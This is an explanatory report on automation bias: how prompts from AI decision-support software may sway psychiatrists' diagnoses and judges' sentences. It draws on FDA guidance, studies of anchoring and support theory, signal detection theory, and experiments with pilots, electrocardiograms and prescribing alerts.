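# Automation Bias and the Influence of AI Decision-Support Prompts on Clinicians and Judges

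## What decision-support prompts are and what automation bias means

Decision-support software gives a professional information, a score, a suggestion or a warning about a case and leaves the decision to that person. A prompt here is the message the software displays, not the instruction a user types into a chatbot. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated advice more weight than it deserves and to neglect evidence against it. Much of the early research concerned pilots, but doctors and judges now use AI tools too, which raises the same concern in clinics and courts.

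In one invented case, a woman who emigrated some years ago and recently lost her mother tells a psychiatrist that she hears her mother's voice at night. The psychiatrist is considering a psychotic disorder when decision-support software displays a message that hearing a dead relative can be a normal part of mourning in some cultures. In a second invented case, a defendant looks at the floor throughout a sentencing hearing. The judge takes this for a lack of remorse, which could mean a longer sentence, and the software displays a message that an averted gaze can signal respect.

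Either message could be true in general but wrong about this particular person. The woman may be grieving in a way her family would recognise, or she may have a psychotic depression that began with the death. The defendant may be deferential, indifferent or just frightened. Much of the research on explanations of this sort concerns questionnaires that clinicians go through with patients and written background reports that judges read. This research doesn't involve AI, so its findings apply to software only with some caution.

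### Kinds of prompt

Software could address the bereaved woman's case in at least six ways. The wordings below are invented too.

| Kind of prompt | What the psychiatrist might see |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | Do not start antipsychotic medication; review in four weeks. |
| Score | Estimated probability of a psychotic disorder: 12 percent. |
| Warning | Patient reports hearing a voice. Check for risk of self-harm. |
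| Question | How do the patient and her family understand the voice? |
| List of alternatives | Consider grief, psychotic depression, schizophrenia, effects of medication. |
| Cultural or contextual flag | Hearing a dead relative can be a normal part of mourning in some cultures. |

Most of these have close equivalents in ordinary medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, gives dozens of examples in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), its guidance on which programs count as devices. One program recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier prescriptions. Another estimates the risk of death within 90 days and within a year of a lung transplant. A third warns of low potassium when a doctor prescribes the heart drug digoxin, and others rank the diagnostic tests a doctor might order.

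Prompts worded as questions are rarer. In *Invisible Judgments*, US magistrate judge Dominguez Braswell (2026) proposes them for courts. The software would record a judge's first inclination, show it again later, and ask whether a perfect match with the final analysis reflects confidence or an untested bias. Dominguez Braswell wants these checkpoints worded as questions so that the judge stays in control, but warns that a poorly designed one could harden a first instinct, so designers should validate them before use.

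The kind of prompt determines what a researcher can count. If a prompt recommends an action, a decision that departs from it is an override, which appears in the records. A cultural flag suggests a way to interpret what someone said or did, without recommending an action. A psychiatrist can take full account of that interpretation and still diagnose psychosis, so the diagnosis alone doesn't show whether the flag was ignored.

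A flag also offers only one reading, and regulators have worried about single answers. According to JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, the FDA reasoned in 2022 that software may invite more automation bias when it gives one selected answer than when it gives a list of options. Tools that gave a single specific answer therefore fell outside the exemption from device rules. The 2026 guidance keeps the general rule, but the agency no longer intends to enforce it where only one option is clinically appropriate. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington calls the older approach difficult to implement in practice. That objection is practical and leaves open whether the FDA's earlier reasoning about automation bias was right. The change also does little to ease the concern about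 the bereavement flag, since grief is hardly the only plausible explanation of the voice.

### Automation bias, its two errors and its opposite

The FDA defines automation bias as a propensity to over-rely on a suggestion from an automated system. An older definition from Mosier and colleagues also describes how it happens. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of automated advice in hiring, quotes the definition, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In other words, people rely on the message instead of looking for themselves. The psychiatrist can therefore give the flag too much weight without consciously deciding to trust it, simply by not asking the next three questions.

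Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice. This would happen if the woman did have a psychotic depression, but the psychiatrist accepted the mourning explanation and sent her home untreated. An omission error is missing something because the system did not point it out. For example, the next patient might also hear a dead relative, but no flag appears because his notes never mention that he is an immigrant. A psychiatrist who has come to rely on flags for cultural questions may not think to ask any. Omission errors are easy to overlook in a discussion of prompts because they happen when no prompt appears.

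Complacency is reduced checking of a system that is usually right. It overlaps with automation bias, and the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) attributes both to where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not remove it. According to the review, both experts and beginners show these tendencies, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If that holds for medicine and law, seniority offers little protection. The FDA holds that automation bias increases when a situation demands urgent action, because the user has too little time to weigh other information, so it does not exempt software meant for critical, time-sensitive decisions.

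People also make the opposite error, under-reliance, which is the rejection of correct advice. Researchers call the habit of ignoring accurate automated recommendations "algorithm aversion". Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, attribute under-reliance to overconfidence in one's own ability, discomfort with machines and memories of a system's past mistakes. They also distinguish trust, which is a state of mind, from reliance, which is what a person does. A judge in a hurry, for example, may follow software that the same judge would rate poorly on a questionnaire. A survey in which doctors say they distrust AI is therefore weak evidence of what they do with its advice.

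### Why a changed decision is not evidence of bias

Good information should change decisions. Software has helped if a psychiatrist learns from it that bereaved people sometimes hear the voice of the person who died, then asks better questions and withdraws a wrong diagnosis. Researchers who only count changed decisions cannot distinguish this psychiatrist from one who simply deferred to the software.

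To tell them apart, a researcher needs the first judgement, the advice, the final judgement and the correct answer. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a scheme by Schemmer and colleagues for cases where the person and the software initially disagree and one of them is right. If the advice is right, switching to it is correct reliance on the AI and keeping the first judgement is under-reliance. If the first judgement is right, keeping it is correct self-reliance and switching is over-reliance. Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong.

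An invented example shows that a clinician who agrees with the software more often can be less accurate. A psychiatrist makes 100 yes-or-no diagnoses and gets 70 right before seeing the software's answers. The software gets 90 right. It corrects 27 of the psychiatrist's 30 errors, makes the same error in the other 3 cases, and is wrong in 7 cases that the psychiatrist got right. If the psychiatrist accepts every answer, agreement with the software is 100 percent and accuracy rises from 70 to 90 percent. A colleague who starts with the same diagnoses, but accepts the 27 good corrections and rejects the 7 bad ones, agrees with the software 93 percent of the time and gets 97 right.

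In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance, Raees and Papangelis (2026) also argue that someone who accepts all the advice of an accurate system is merely complying, however good the results look. This standard is demanding, because a psychiatrist who cannot tell the 7 cases from the 27 does best to accept all 34, and will then follow some wrong advice without having reasoned badly. One commission error therefore does not prove automation bias without something more, such as evidence in the file that exposed the mistake and that the psychiatrist ignored or never opened.

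Comparing assisted decisions with unaided ones also helps. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with prescription alerts, correct decision support reduced prescribing errors by 58.8 percent and incorrect support increased them by 86.6 percent. People were responding to the software in both conditions, but only the increase in errors measures the harm from relying on it.

Few studies so far have measured appropriate reliance objectively. Raees and Papangelis began with 729 search results and kept 22 studies that did. They excluded several others that recorded only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 used novices, which limits how far their findings apply to judges and doctors.

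Cultural flags fit the scheme badly because it assumes that advice is either right or wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that the output of large language models (LLMs), the text-trained systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can be partly correct or a matter of opinion. "Can signal respect" is nearly impossible to falsify, because it remains true even if the judge is wrong to apply it to this defendant.

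### Steering effects

A steering effect is a change in decisions that a prompt causes through its presence, wording, timing or display, and that the information it adds does not justify. Whether a change counts as steering therefore depends on what the professional learned from the prompt. If the psychiatrist already knew that mourners sometimes hear the dead, had asked about it, and had found other signs of psychosis, the flag adds no information. If the psychiatrist softens the diagnosis because of the flag anyway, that change is a steering effect.

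Whether a flag adds information depends partly on what triggers it. If the software displays the mourning message for every immigrant who reports a voice, the psychiatrist learns nothing from it about this woman beyond what she or he has already read in the notes. If the message appears only when a program has found details in the record that tend to go with ordinary grief, it is weak evidence of ordinary grief. The psychiatrist usually cannot tell which, and may well read meaning into an automatic message.

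A fairly clean way to detect steering is to give two groups of judges the same facts about averted gaze but present them differently, for example in red or grey letters, or before or after the hearing. If the sentences they impose differ by more than chance would produce, the information cannot explain the difference, because both groups had it. Comparing judges who see a flag with judges who don't is harder to interpret, because the flag may have taught the first group something. Steering can also improve a decision by luck. A judge who reads too much into posture might sentence more fairly after seeing a flag, even if the flag gave no good reason for the change. Whether the prompt steered judges and whether their decisions improved are therefore separate questions. Signal detection theory makes a related distinction between how well a person tells two kinds of case apart and how much evidence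 the person needs before saying yes.

### What clinics and courts use now

Most physicians in the United States now use AI at work, though mainly for things other than advice on a diagnosis. In an American Medical Association (AMA) survey in early 2026, 81 percent reported using it, up from 38 percent in 2023, according to the AMA's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. The most common uses were summarising medical research and clinical documentation. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA: Physicians' use of AI doubled from 2023 to 2026* reports that the survey covered nearly 1,700 physicians and that 39 percent use AI to summarise research and standards of care. An AI summary selects what the doctor reads, but it is not a prompt about a particular patient.

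Federal judges use AI less often. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) emailed a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active judges in the courts they covered, and 112 replied. A little over 60 percent of those had used at least one of twelve listed tools in their work, but only 22.4 percent did so weekly or daily. The most common use was legal research (30 percent), followed by document review (15.5 percent). All twelve tools were chatbots or legal-research products, so these figures exclude the risk scores that some courts consult on bail and sentencing. Judges with strong views on AI may also have been more or less likely to reply.

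Reported AI use depends heavily on who is asked. For the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, researchers interviewed 13 state and federal judges in late 2025. All of them used generative AI, as Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports, but they were early adopters, and their main benefit was faster administrative work. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) describes some federal judges exploring uses closer to the decision itself, including jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings. Cultural flags are not among the leading uses for clinicians or judges.

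### How researchers study a prompt

In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets the prompt. A hospital could randomly assign half its psychiatrists to software with the mourning flag and half to the same software without it. With enough psychiatrists, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, so a clear difference in their diagnoses must come from the flag. To find out whether the flag improved the diagnoses, researchers would also have to establish what was really wrong with the patients, perhaps by following them for six months.

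A vignette experiment uses written cases whose details the researchers vary at random. Two hundred judges might read about the same burglary; in half the copies the defendant looks at the floor, and half of each version carries the flag. Researchers can change a single word this way and see what it does, which no working court would allow. The weakness is that a judge with a sheet of paper has no defendant to look at, and nobody goes to prison. (The categories overlap, since a randomised trial can use written cases too.)

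Observational studies analyze real decisions, usually from clinic or court records, without controlling who saw which prompts. They may cover many thousands of decisions, but software does not display flags at random. If psychiatrists diagnose psychosis less often in flagged patients, the flag may have influenced them, or the flagged patients may have been less ill to begin with. Researchers cannot tell which from the raw comparison.

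## How a suggested interpretation can change a judgement

A randomised trial could show that the mourning flag changed psychiatrists' diagnoses without showing why. If psychiatrists learned something from the flag, the prompt's writer may have nothing to fix, but if they simply deferred to an official-looking message, a different message might serve them better. Psychologists have proposed several mechanisms, mostly before AI tools reached clinics. The experiments behind them tested prosecutors' demands, lists of diagnoses and written instructions, so they show how suggestions can affect judgement but not whether software has the same effects.

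### How far a sound flag should move the psychiatrist

Some movement is justified, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the amount. In its simplest form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how often the evidence turns up when a hypothesis is true, divided by how often it turns up when the hypothesis is false. Suppose that, leaving the voice aside, the psychiatrist puts the bereaved woman's chance of a psychotic disorder at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4. The psychiatrist also believes that 60 percent of mourners like her with a psychotic disorder would report a similar voice, but only 5 percent of those without one. The likelihood ratio is then 12, which raises the odds to 3 to 1, or a probability of 75 percent. These figures are invented for illustration.

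After the flag appears, the psychiatrist looks into the matter and learns that the figure for mourners from this woman's background is nearer 30 percent. The likelihood ratio drops to 2, the odds to 1 to 2, and the probability from 75 to 33 percent. So a fall of 42 percentage points can be reasonable. A colleague who already knew the 30 percent figure would have put the probability at 33 percent from the start and should not change it after seeing the flag.

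The flag's wording alone doesn't justify an estimate of 33 percent, however. "Can be a normal part of mourning in some cultures" is true whether 1 percent of mourners hear the voice or 60 percent do. At 1 percent, the woman's probability of psychosis would be 94 percent, higher than the psychiatrist's estimate before the flag. At 60 percent, hearing the voice would not be evidence either way, and the probability would be 20 percent. The psychiatrist has to guess the rate, which makes the estimate easy to influence.

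A flag that appears only for some patients is also evidence. If it appears for 60 percent of mourners who report a voice and 30 percent of psychotic patients who do, it halves the odds of psychosis and lowers the informed colleague's estimate from 33 to 20 percent. This holds only if the program picked up details that the colleague had not already weighed. If both read the same notes, the colleague would be counting the same facts twice.

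Evidence that the flag does not address still counts as much as it did before. Suppose the woman also believes she is being punished for her mother's death, and that this belief is four times as common in psychotic disorders as in ordinary grief. If the belief and the voice are independent within each diagnosis, the odds of a psychotic disorder rise from 1 to 2 to 2 to 1, a probability of 67 percent. A psychiatrist who reads the flag about mourning and stops considering the woman's belief about punishment is showing automation bias.

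### Anchoring on a number

Anchoring is the drift of an estimate towards a number, called the anchor, that someone saw before making it. Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack tested whether anchoring affects sentencing even when the anchor is plainly irrelevant, in *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006). As Englich describes in *Blind or Biased?* (2006), judges and prosecutors with an average of thirteen years' experience read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a prosecutor's demand of either three or nine months on probation, which the researchers told them was random. Those who saw the higher demand gave longer sentences.

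The participants may not have believed that the number was random. So in a further experiment, junior lawyers produced the demand themselves by throwing dice, which the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. The number still shifted the sentences they gave, though 79 percent of the lawyers said it was irrelevant to their decision.

The researchers propose that considering a number as a possible answer brings to mind the facts that fit it. In their fourth study, incriminating arguments came to mind more readily after a high demand than after a low one. On a rival account, scale distortion, the number changes only how people use the scale of months, not their view of the case. Scale distortion gives no reason to expect an effect from a cultural flag, because the flag contains no number. If the first explanation is right, a judge who has just read that an averted gaze can signal respect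 might more easily recall the defendant's polite answers than the shrug. That extension is plausible, but experiments with numbers don't test it.

Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021), in *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, combined 29 studies with 8,549 participants. Seeing an anchor shifted decisions by 0.58 standard deviations compared with seeing none, conventionally a medium effect. The gap between the decisions of people who saw high anchors and those who saw low ones was 0.91. Small studies with striking results are more likely to be published, and correcting for this reduced the figures to 0.40 and 0.62. Anchors shifted legal professionals' decisions slightly less than laypeople's, but the difference could be due to chance. Whether the number used as an anchor was relevant to the case also made no clear difference.

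The loaded-dice result now looks less secure. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger analysis covering 2,601 effects from many fields, also found a large average effect, but the effect was reduced or absent when the numbers were random. The dice result is therefore a poor basis for concluding that judges will follow any figure on a screen. There is much stronger evidence that numbers put forward in a case pull sentences towards them. A risk score is such a number, so anchoring is likely, but it is hard to identify because a judge should move some way towards an informative score.

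In *Combined anchoring* (2021), an experiment with 475 German law students, the prosecution's and the defence's recommendations both influenced decisions, and their order made no difference. The results fitted best with each recommendation influencing different people. If judges responded the same way, showing them a high and a low estimate instead of one number might make the average sentence about right but spread individual sentences for the same crime further apart.

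### Naming one possibility and leaving out the rest

Support theory explains how words alone can shift a probability. Tversky and Koehler (2002), in *Support Theory*, restate an account they first published in 1994, in which people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. The judged probability of a hypothesis H against an alternative A is

P(H, A) = s(H) / [s(H) + s(A)]

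where s is the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description. Naming the possibilities inside a vague description usually strengthens it. If psychosis has support of 3 and "something else" has support of 2, the psychiatrist puts psychosis at 60 percent. If naming grief raises the support for "something else" to 4, psychosis falls to 43 percent, although nothing about the patient has changed.

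Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) found in *Probability Judgment in Medicine* that naming more possible diagnoses changed doctors' probability estimates. They gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a short case of a young woman with pain in the lower right abdomen. Half the doctors estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half estimated the same list with three more diagnoses, including appendicitis, named before "none of the above". The total probability of everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy should have been the same in both groups, but it was 50 percent with the short list and 69 percent with the long one. The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31 percent with the short list and 16 percent with the long one.

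The longer list may simply have reminded some doctors of appendicitis, which would be useful. But forgetting cannot explain what happened when Redelmeier and his colleagues asked 52 physicians in Tel Aviv about a man with a heart attack. Each physician estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year, survival for one to ten years, or survival beyond ten. The average answers should have added up to 100 percent, but they added up to 164. Each group gave too much weight to the outcome it was asked about, though the physicians presumably hadn't forgotten that people can live longer or die sooner.

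The inflation seems to come from leaving the alternatives vague, though the researchers allow that people may also take a question as a hint that the outcome is fairly likely. If hints explained the inflation, estimates from two groups asked about opposite outcomes should also total more than 100 percent. But one group of medical students judged a man's chance of surviving his hospital stay at 78 percent, and another judged the same man's chance of dying there at 21 percent, a total of 99.

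The bereavement flag names grief but not psychotic depression or the effects of medication, so the theory predicts that a psychiatrist will give grief too much probability and the others too little. Replacing the flag with a list of possible diagnoses should reduce this error, but it could also lead the hospital to order more tests. In the last of these experiments, 148 medical students considered a woman with lupus, fever and a headache. When the text mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20 percent recommended a brain scan. When it also mentioned four more serious conditions, 32 percent did. It is unclear whether the extra scans would have been wasteful, because she was taking steroids, which make unusual infections more likely.

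### Considering the opposite

A flag might also help by making the psychiatrist argue against a first impression. In two experiments from the 1980s, psychologists led people to consider the opposite of what they believed, either by instructing them to do so or by giving them material that made the opposite possibility stand out. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. A cultural flag resembles the second method when the psychiatrist is leaning towards psychosis. If the psychiatrist already favours grief, the same flag only supports that view, and a prompt about psychotic depression would be useful instead. Software can't determine whether its flag challenges or supports the psychiatrist's view without information about what that view is.

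Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that, in a real-world setting, a number given to experts influenced their estimates less when the experts listed arguments against it. But asking for too many arguments can have the reverse effect.

In *When Debiasing Backfires*, Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) studied hindsight bias, the feeling that an outcome was predictable all along. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some were told which side had won, then were asked to list either two or ten ways the other side could have won and to estimate the probability of that other result. Those asked for two ways put it at 45 percent, while those asked for ten, who listed fewer than seven on average, put it at 24 percent. Students who didn't know the outcome gave an average of 55 percent for whichever side they were asked about. The researchers suggest that people notice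 how hard the task is and conclude that there can't have been many ways for things to go differently.

A second experiment also found the backfire, but gave weaker evidence that short lists help. Students who knew the outcome and listed no alternatives judged it 58 percent likely, while those who listed two said 54 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. With ten, the figure rose to 68 percent. *Debiasing the hindsight bias*, a later study, supports the explanation that the backfire comes from the difficulty of listing many alternatives. The effect disappeared when people attributed that difficulty to their own lack of knowledge.

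The participants were students writing about an unfamiliar war, and an experienced psychiatrist may easily think of six explanations for a voice. Still, the result suggests one way Dominguez Braswell's fear about courtroom checkpoints could come true. If a judge is asked for ten reasons why a first inclination might be wrong and gets stuck after four, the judge could become surer of that inclination. Software that supplies the alternatives would avoid this problem, but it would also do some of the professional's thinking.

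### Stereotypes and the authority of the source

A flag about culture also draws attention to the patient's or defendant's group. This may bring to mind other associations with that group, which psychologists call stereotype activation. In *Implicit stereotyping and medical decisions*, researchers showed doctors images of Black or White men too briefly to be noticed, then displayed words and timed the doctors' responses. After a Black face, doctors responded faster to the names of diseases stereotypically linked with African Americans. Some of these diseases have a genetic basis, but others, such as drug abuse, have no biological link to the group.

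Faster responses show a mental association, but doctors might hold one without letting it affect a diagnosis. Findings from images and numbers shown too briefly to notice also deserve caution. In *Evidence against subliminal anchoring*, Röseler, Schütz and colleagues (2021) repeated two experiments with numbers flashed in this way and found no effect, though anchoring is a different phenomenon from stereotyping. A cultural flag is visible, so a psychiatrist can notice its influence and resist it, or overcorrect. A message meant to explain the defendant's averted gaze might make the judge more lenient about remorse, but it might also prompt unfounded ideas about the defendant's family or likelihood of reoffending. We can't tell from the mechanism which effect would be stronger.

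A suggested interpretation can change a judgement when people defer to a presumed expert. In an early experiment, mental health professionals heard a renowned colleague describe a man as psychotic, then watched an interview in which the man's behaviour was healthy by several criteria. The researchers had arranged for the colleague to give a false opinion. The professionals tended to diagnose mental illness, so the opinion seems to have outweighed what they saw. Trusting an eminent colleague is generally reasonable, and the experiment doesn't show whether hospital software has similar prestige.

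Anchoring doesn't need this kind of authority. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes an experiment in which a computer science student played the prosecutor. Judges who considered the student's demand of 34 months gave sentences almost eight months longer than judges who considered a demand of 12 months. Few judges would defer to a computer science student on sentencing. But most real prompts combine a suggestion with an institution's name, so anchoring and deference to authority could both affect a judgement at the same time, along with workload and divided attention.

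### What a shift in diagnoses does to accuracy

Whichever mechanism is responsible, signal detection theory can show whether a flag has helped psychiatrists tell ill patients from well ones or only changed how much evidence they demand. H is the hit rate, the share of ill patients whom psychiatrists diagnose as ill. F is the false-alarm rate, the share of patients without the illness who get the diagnosis anyway. Then

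sensitivity: d' = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 80 percent becomes 0.84 and 20 percent becomes −0.84. In the model, the strength of the evidence for illness varies between patients and follows two bell curves of equal width, one for ill patients and one for the rest. The psychiatrist diagnoses illness whenever the evidence passes a cut-off. Sensitivity is the distance between the peaks of the curves. The criterion is the cut-off's distance from the midpoint between the peaks, and a positive value means that the psychiatrist requires evidence stronger than the midpoint.

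Suppose the mourning flag cuts the hit rate from 80 to 60 percent and the false-alarm rate from 20 to 8 percent.

| | Without the flag | With the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 80% | 60% |
| False-alarm rate | 20% | 8% |
| Sensitivity, d' | 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68 | 0.25 + 1.41 = 1.66 |
| Criterion, c | 0 | 0.58 |
| Accuracy if half the patients are ill | 80% | 76% |
| Accuracy if a tenth are ill | 80% | 89% |

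The flag makes psychiatrists more reluctant to diagnose psychosis but no better at telling which patients have it. Whether this raises accuracy depends on the share of patients who have psychosis. If half of 1,000 patients have it, psychiatrists miss 100 more cases and avoid 60 false diagnoses. If a tenth have it, they miss 20 more cases and avoid 108 false diagnoses. The break-even point is 37.5 percent, so the flag could lower accuracy on a ward for severe illness and raise it in general practice.

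Even after rising to 89 percent, accuracy is below the 90 percent that a psychiatrist would score by never diagnosing psychosis. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of AI in judicial decisions, make the same point about predicting crime. If fewer than 5 percent of those arrested reoffend, a model that never predicts reoffending is right more than 95 percent of the time. Accuracy also counts false diagnoses and missed cases equally. With a tenth of the patients ill, the flag prevents 5.4 false diagnoses for each extra case it causes psychiatrists to miss. If sending home a patient with untreated psychotic depression is ten times as bad as a false diagnosis, the flag does more harm than good.

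Courts face the same trade-off. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe stricter judges as accepting more needless detention to avoid releasing people who will offend, and more lenient judges as accepting the reverse. A flag that only changed judges' threshold for detention would be like reassigning cases from strict judges to lenient ones. That might be a good policy, but a court should be open about choosing which errors to accept.

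A flag that gave psychiatrists better information would instead raise their sensitivity. If it led them to ask about the voice, and they cleared more mourners without missing any more ill patients, the hit rate would stay at 80 percent while false alarms fell to 8 percent. Sensitivity would rise from 1.68 to about 2.25.

### Where the mechanisms make different predictions

Each of these mechanisms could reduce the number of psychosis diagnoses, so researchers cannot use that result alone to distinguish between them. They could do so by changing one feature of the prompt or its setting.

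| Mechanism | What researchers could change | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | Explain bereavement voices to everyone first | The flag then has little effect |
| Anchoring | Replace the score with a higher or lower one | Estimates follow the number, even from an unqualified source |
| Support theory | Name other explanations beside grief | Grief loses probability to them |
| Considering the opposite | Ask for two alternatives or for ten | Two do no harm; ten strengthen the first impression if they are hard to find |
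| Stereotype activation | Mention the patient's group or leave it out | Mentioning it also changes judgements unrelated to the voice |
| Deference | Attribute the same words to a specialist or a student | The specialist's version has more effect |

Some of these comparisons are better tests than others. Changing the named source while keeping the words the same is a good test of deference, because none of the other mechanisms requires an expert. The test of learning is weaker, because psychiatrists who have just had a lesson on bereavement may respond to a flag on the same subject as a reminder. For scores, researchers can measure the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves from their first judgement towards the advice, as a share of the distance between the two. However, anchoring, deference and sensible learning could each produce a large share.

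Anchoring and support theory are hardest to tell apart when the prompt is purely verbal. If the anchoring researchers are right about which facts come to mind, both accounts predict that a psychiatrist who has seen the mourning flag will recall more of what fits grief, so a memory test would not distinguish them. Adding a number to the prompt might. If psychiatrists read either "12 percent of such patients are psychotic" or "40 percent of such patients are psychotic", and know that the researchers drew the figure at random, anchoring predicts that the figure will still affect their judgements, while support theory gives no reason why it should. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* suggests that this effect may be small, in which case the experiment would need many psychiatrists to detect it.

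## Human-factors experiments from cockpits to prescribing

Researchers first measured automation bias in simulated cockpits, where every decision had a correct answer, so they could count errors directly. That is much harder with a prison sentence or a psychiatric diagnosis. The software was simple by today's standards, so the error rates from the 1990s and 2000s should not be taken as estimates for current AI. The method has remained more useful than those rates, and other researchers later used it to study how people read electrocardiograms and prescribe drugs.

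### Students and pilots in simulated flight

In *Automation*, Skitka describes an experiment for NASA in which 80 students flew a simplified aircraft on a computer. They used a joystick to follow a moving target, pressed a button whenever they passed a marker on a map, and responded when a gauge entered its red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitor that announced these events and told them what to do. The researchers told this group that the monitor could be wrong but that the gauges and map never were.

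Each student had to respond to 100 events. The monitor handled 88 correctly, failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. Students with the monitor missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41 percent), while those without it missed only 0.18 of the same events (3 percent), so the events were evidently easy to spot for anyone who was looking. Students with the monitor also followed, on average, 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although an accurate gauge or map on the same screen contradicted them.

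The monitor still helped overall. Students who had it responded correctly to 88.7 of the 100 events, compared with 83.7 for those who didn't. They gained about 11 correct responses where the monitor was right and lost about 6 where it was wrong. At those rates, the gains and losses would cancel out if the monitor were wrong about 20 percent of the time and students relied on it just as heavily.

The students underrated the monitor, thinking it announced 81 percent of events when it announced 94 percent, so blind faith doesn't explain these errors. Students who said the monitor let them off-load responsibility made more errors of both kinds. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions made fewer errors, but that may only mean that they had caught more of its failures.

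In a second experiment, Skitka tested whether a colleague would reduce errors. Of 144 students, 48 flew alone and the rest flew in pairs. In each pair, the second student shared the monitoring while also doing multiplication problems. On average, crews missed 1.85 of six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Working in pairs made no significant difference to either figure, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a second busy doctor will catch what the first one misses.

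Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, ran simulated flights with pilots who were used to highly automated cockpits. Accounts of the group's results conflict. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, all the pilots acted on a false engine-fire warning. According to a later review, a 1997 paper by the same group found no commission errors and an omission rate of 55 percent. The commission rate for pilots is uncertain, but professional training did not prevent omissions.

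### Where attention goes

The flight task illustrates Parasuraman and Manzey's account of attention. A student who has to keep a joystick on target can't watch four gauges continuously. If the monitor usually signals problems, checking the gauges rarely reveals anything new, so the student checks them less often. This complacency is a fairly sensible way to manage a heavy workload as long as the monitor works.

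Automation bias can also occur when someone has only one task, because the automated message takes up attention that the person would otherwise give to other evidence. A psychiatrist with an uninterrupted hour for the bereaved woman could still spend most of that time discussing mourning because it appeared in the flag.

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites experiments in which people followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information they needed to refute it, a failure of attention known as "looking but not seeing". A log showing that the psychiatrist opened the woman's earlier notes is therefore weak evidence that the psychiatrist took them into account.

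In Parasuraman and Manzey's model, this pattern reinforces itself. Each uneventful session with a reliable system makes checking seem less necessary. Noticing a failure restores some vigilance, but people who have stopped checking notice fewer failures.

### Wrong advice in medicine before 2010

Goddard (2012), in *Automation Bias and Prescribing Decision Support*, searched medical, psychological and engineering databases for studies of how people use automated advice. The search found 13,821 papers, of which 74 met the criteria, and was also the basis of a journal review with Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt. Most of the 74 were about healthcare or aviation. Few had set out to study automation bias, so the relevant figures often had to be picked out from other results.

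Only four of the studies were similar enough to combine. In three, doctors read electrocardiograms (tracings of the heart's electrical activity) with or without a computer's interpretation. When the software was wrong, people who used it made the corresponding error in 54 percent of decisions, compared with 42 percent for those without it. The pooled risk ratio was 1.26 (95 percent confidence interval 1.11 to 1.44), so wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by about a quarter.

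The 42 percent shows how many of these mistakes people would have made unaided. The pooled estimate has two weaknesses. The fourth study compared nurses checking computer-generated drug orders with nurses checking handwritten ones, so it hardly tests the effect of advice. The calculation also treats decisions as independent, although 30 doctors in one study made 360 of them, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

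Four other studies directly measured how often people switched from a correct answer to a wrong one, by recording their answers before and after they consulted a diagnostic program or an electronic reference source. This happened in 6, 7, 8 and 11 percent of cases. In the study with the 6 percent figure, people switched from a wrong answer to the correct one in 12 percent of cases, a net gain.

These percentages look small partly because they include cases in which the person's initial answer was already wrong. In the study with the 7 percent figure, 29 percent of the initial answers were correct, so people abandoned about a quarter of their correct answers. Even so, accuracy rose from 29 to 50 percent. None of the four studies had a control group for these changes, and some people might have changed their answers on a second look without any software.

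### Prescribing with faulty alerts

David Lyell and colleagues tested both kinds of error in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017). They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one clear and serious error, such as a drug that was unsafe for that patient. The software gave no alerts for three patients, warned about the error for another three, and for the remaining three missed the error and warned against a safe medicine.

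The researchers told the students that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and instructed them to check every alert against the program's built-in drug reference.

| | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed the prescribing error (omission) | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Left out the safe medicine (commission) | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

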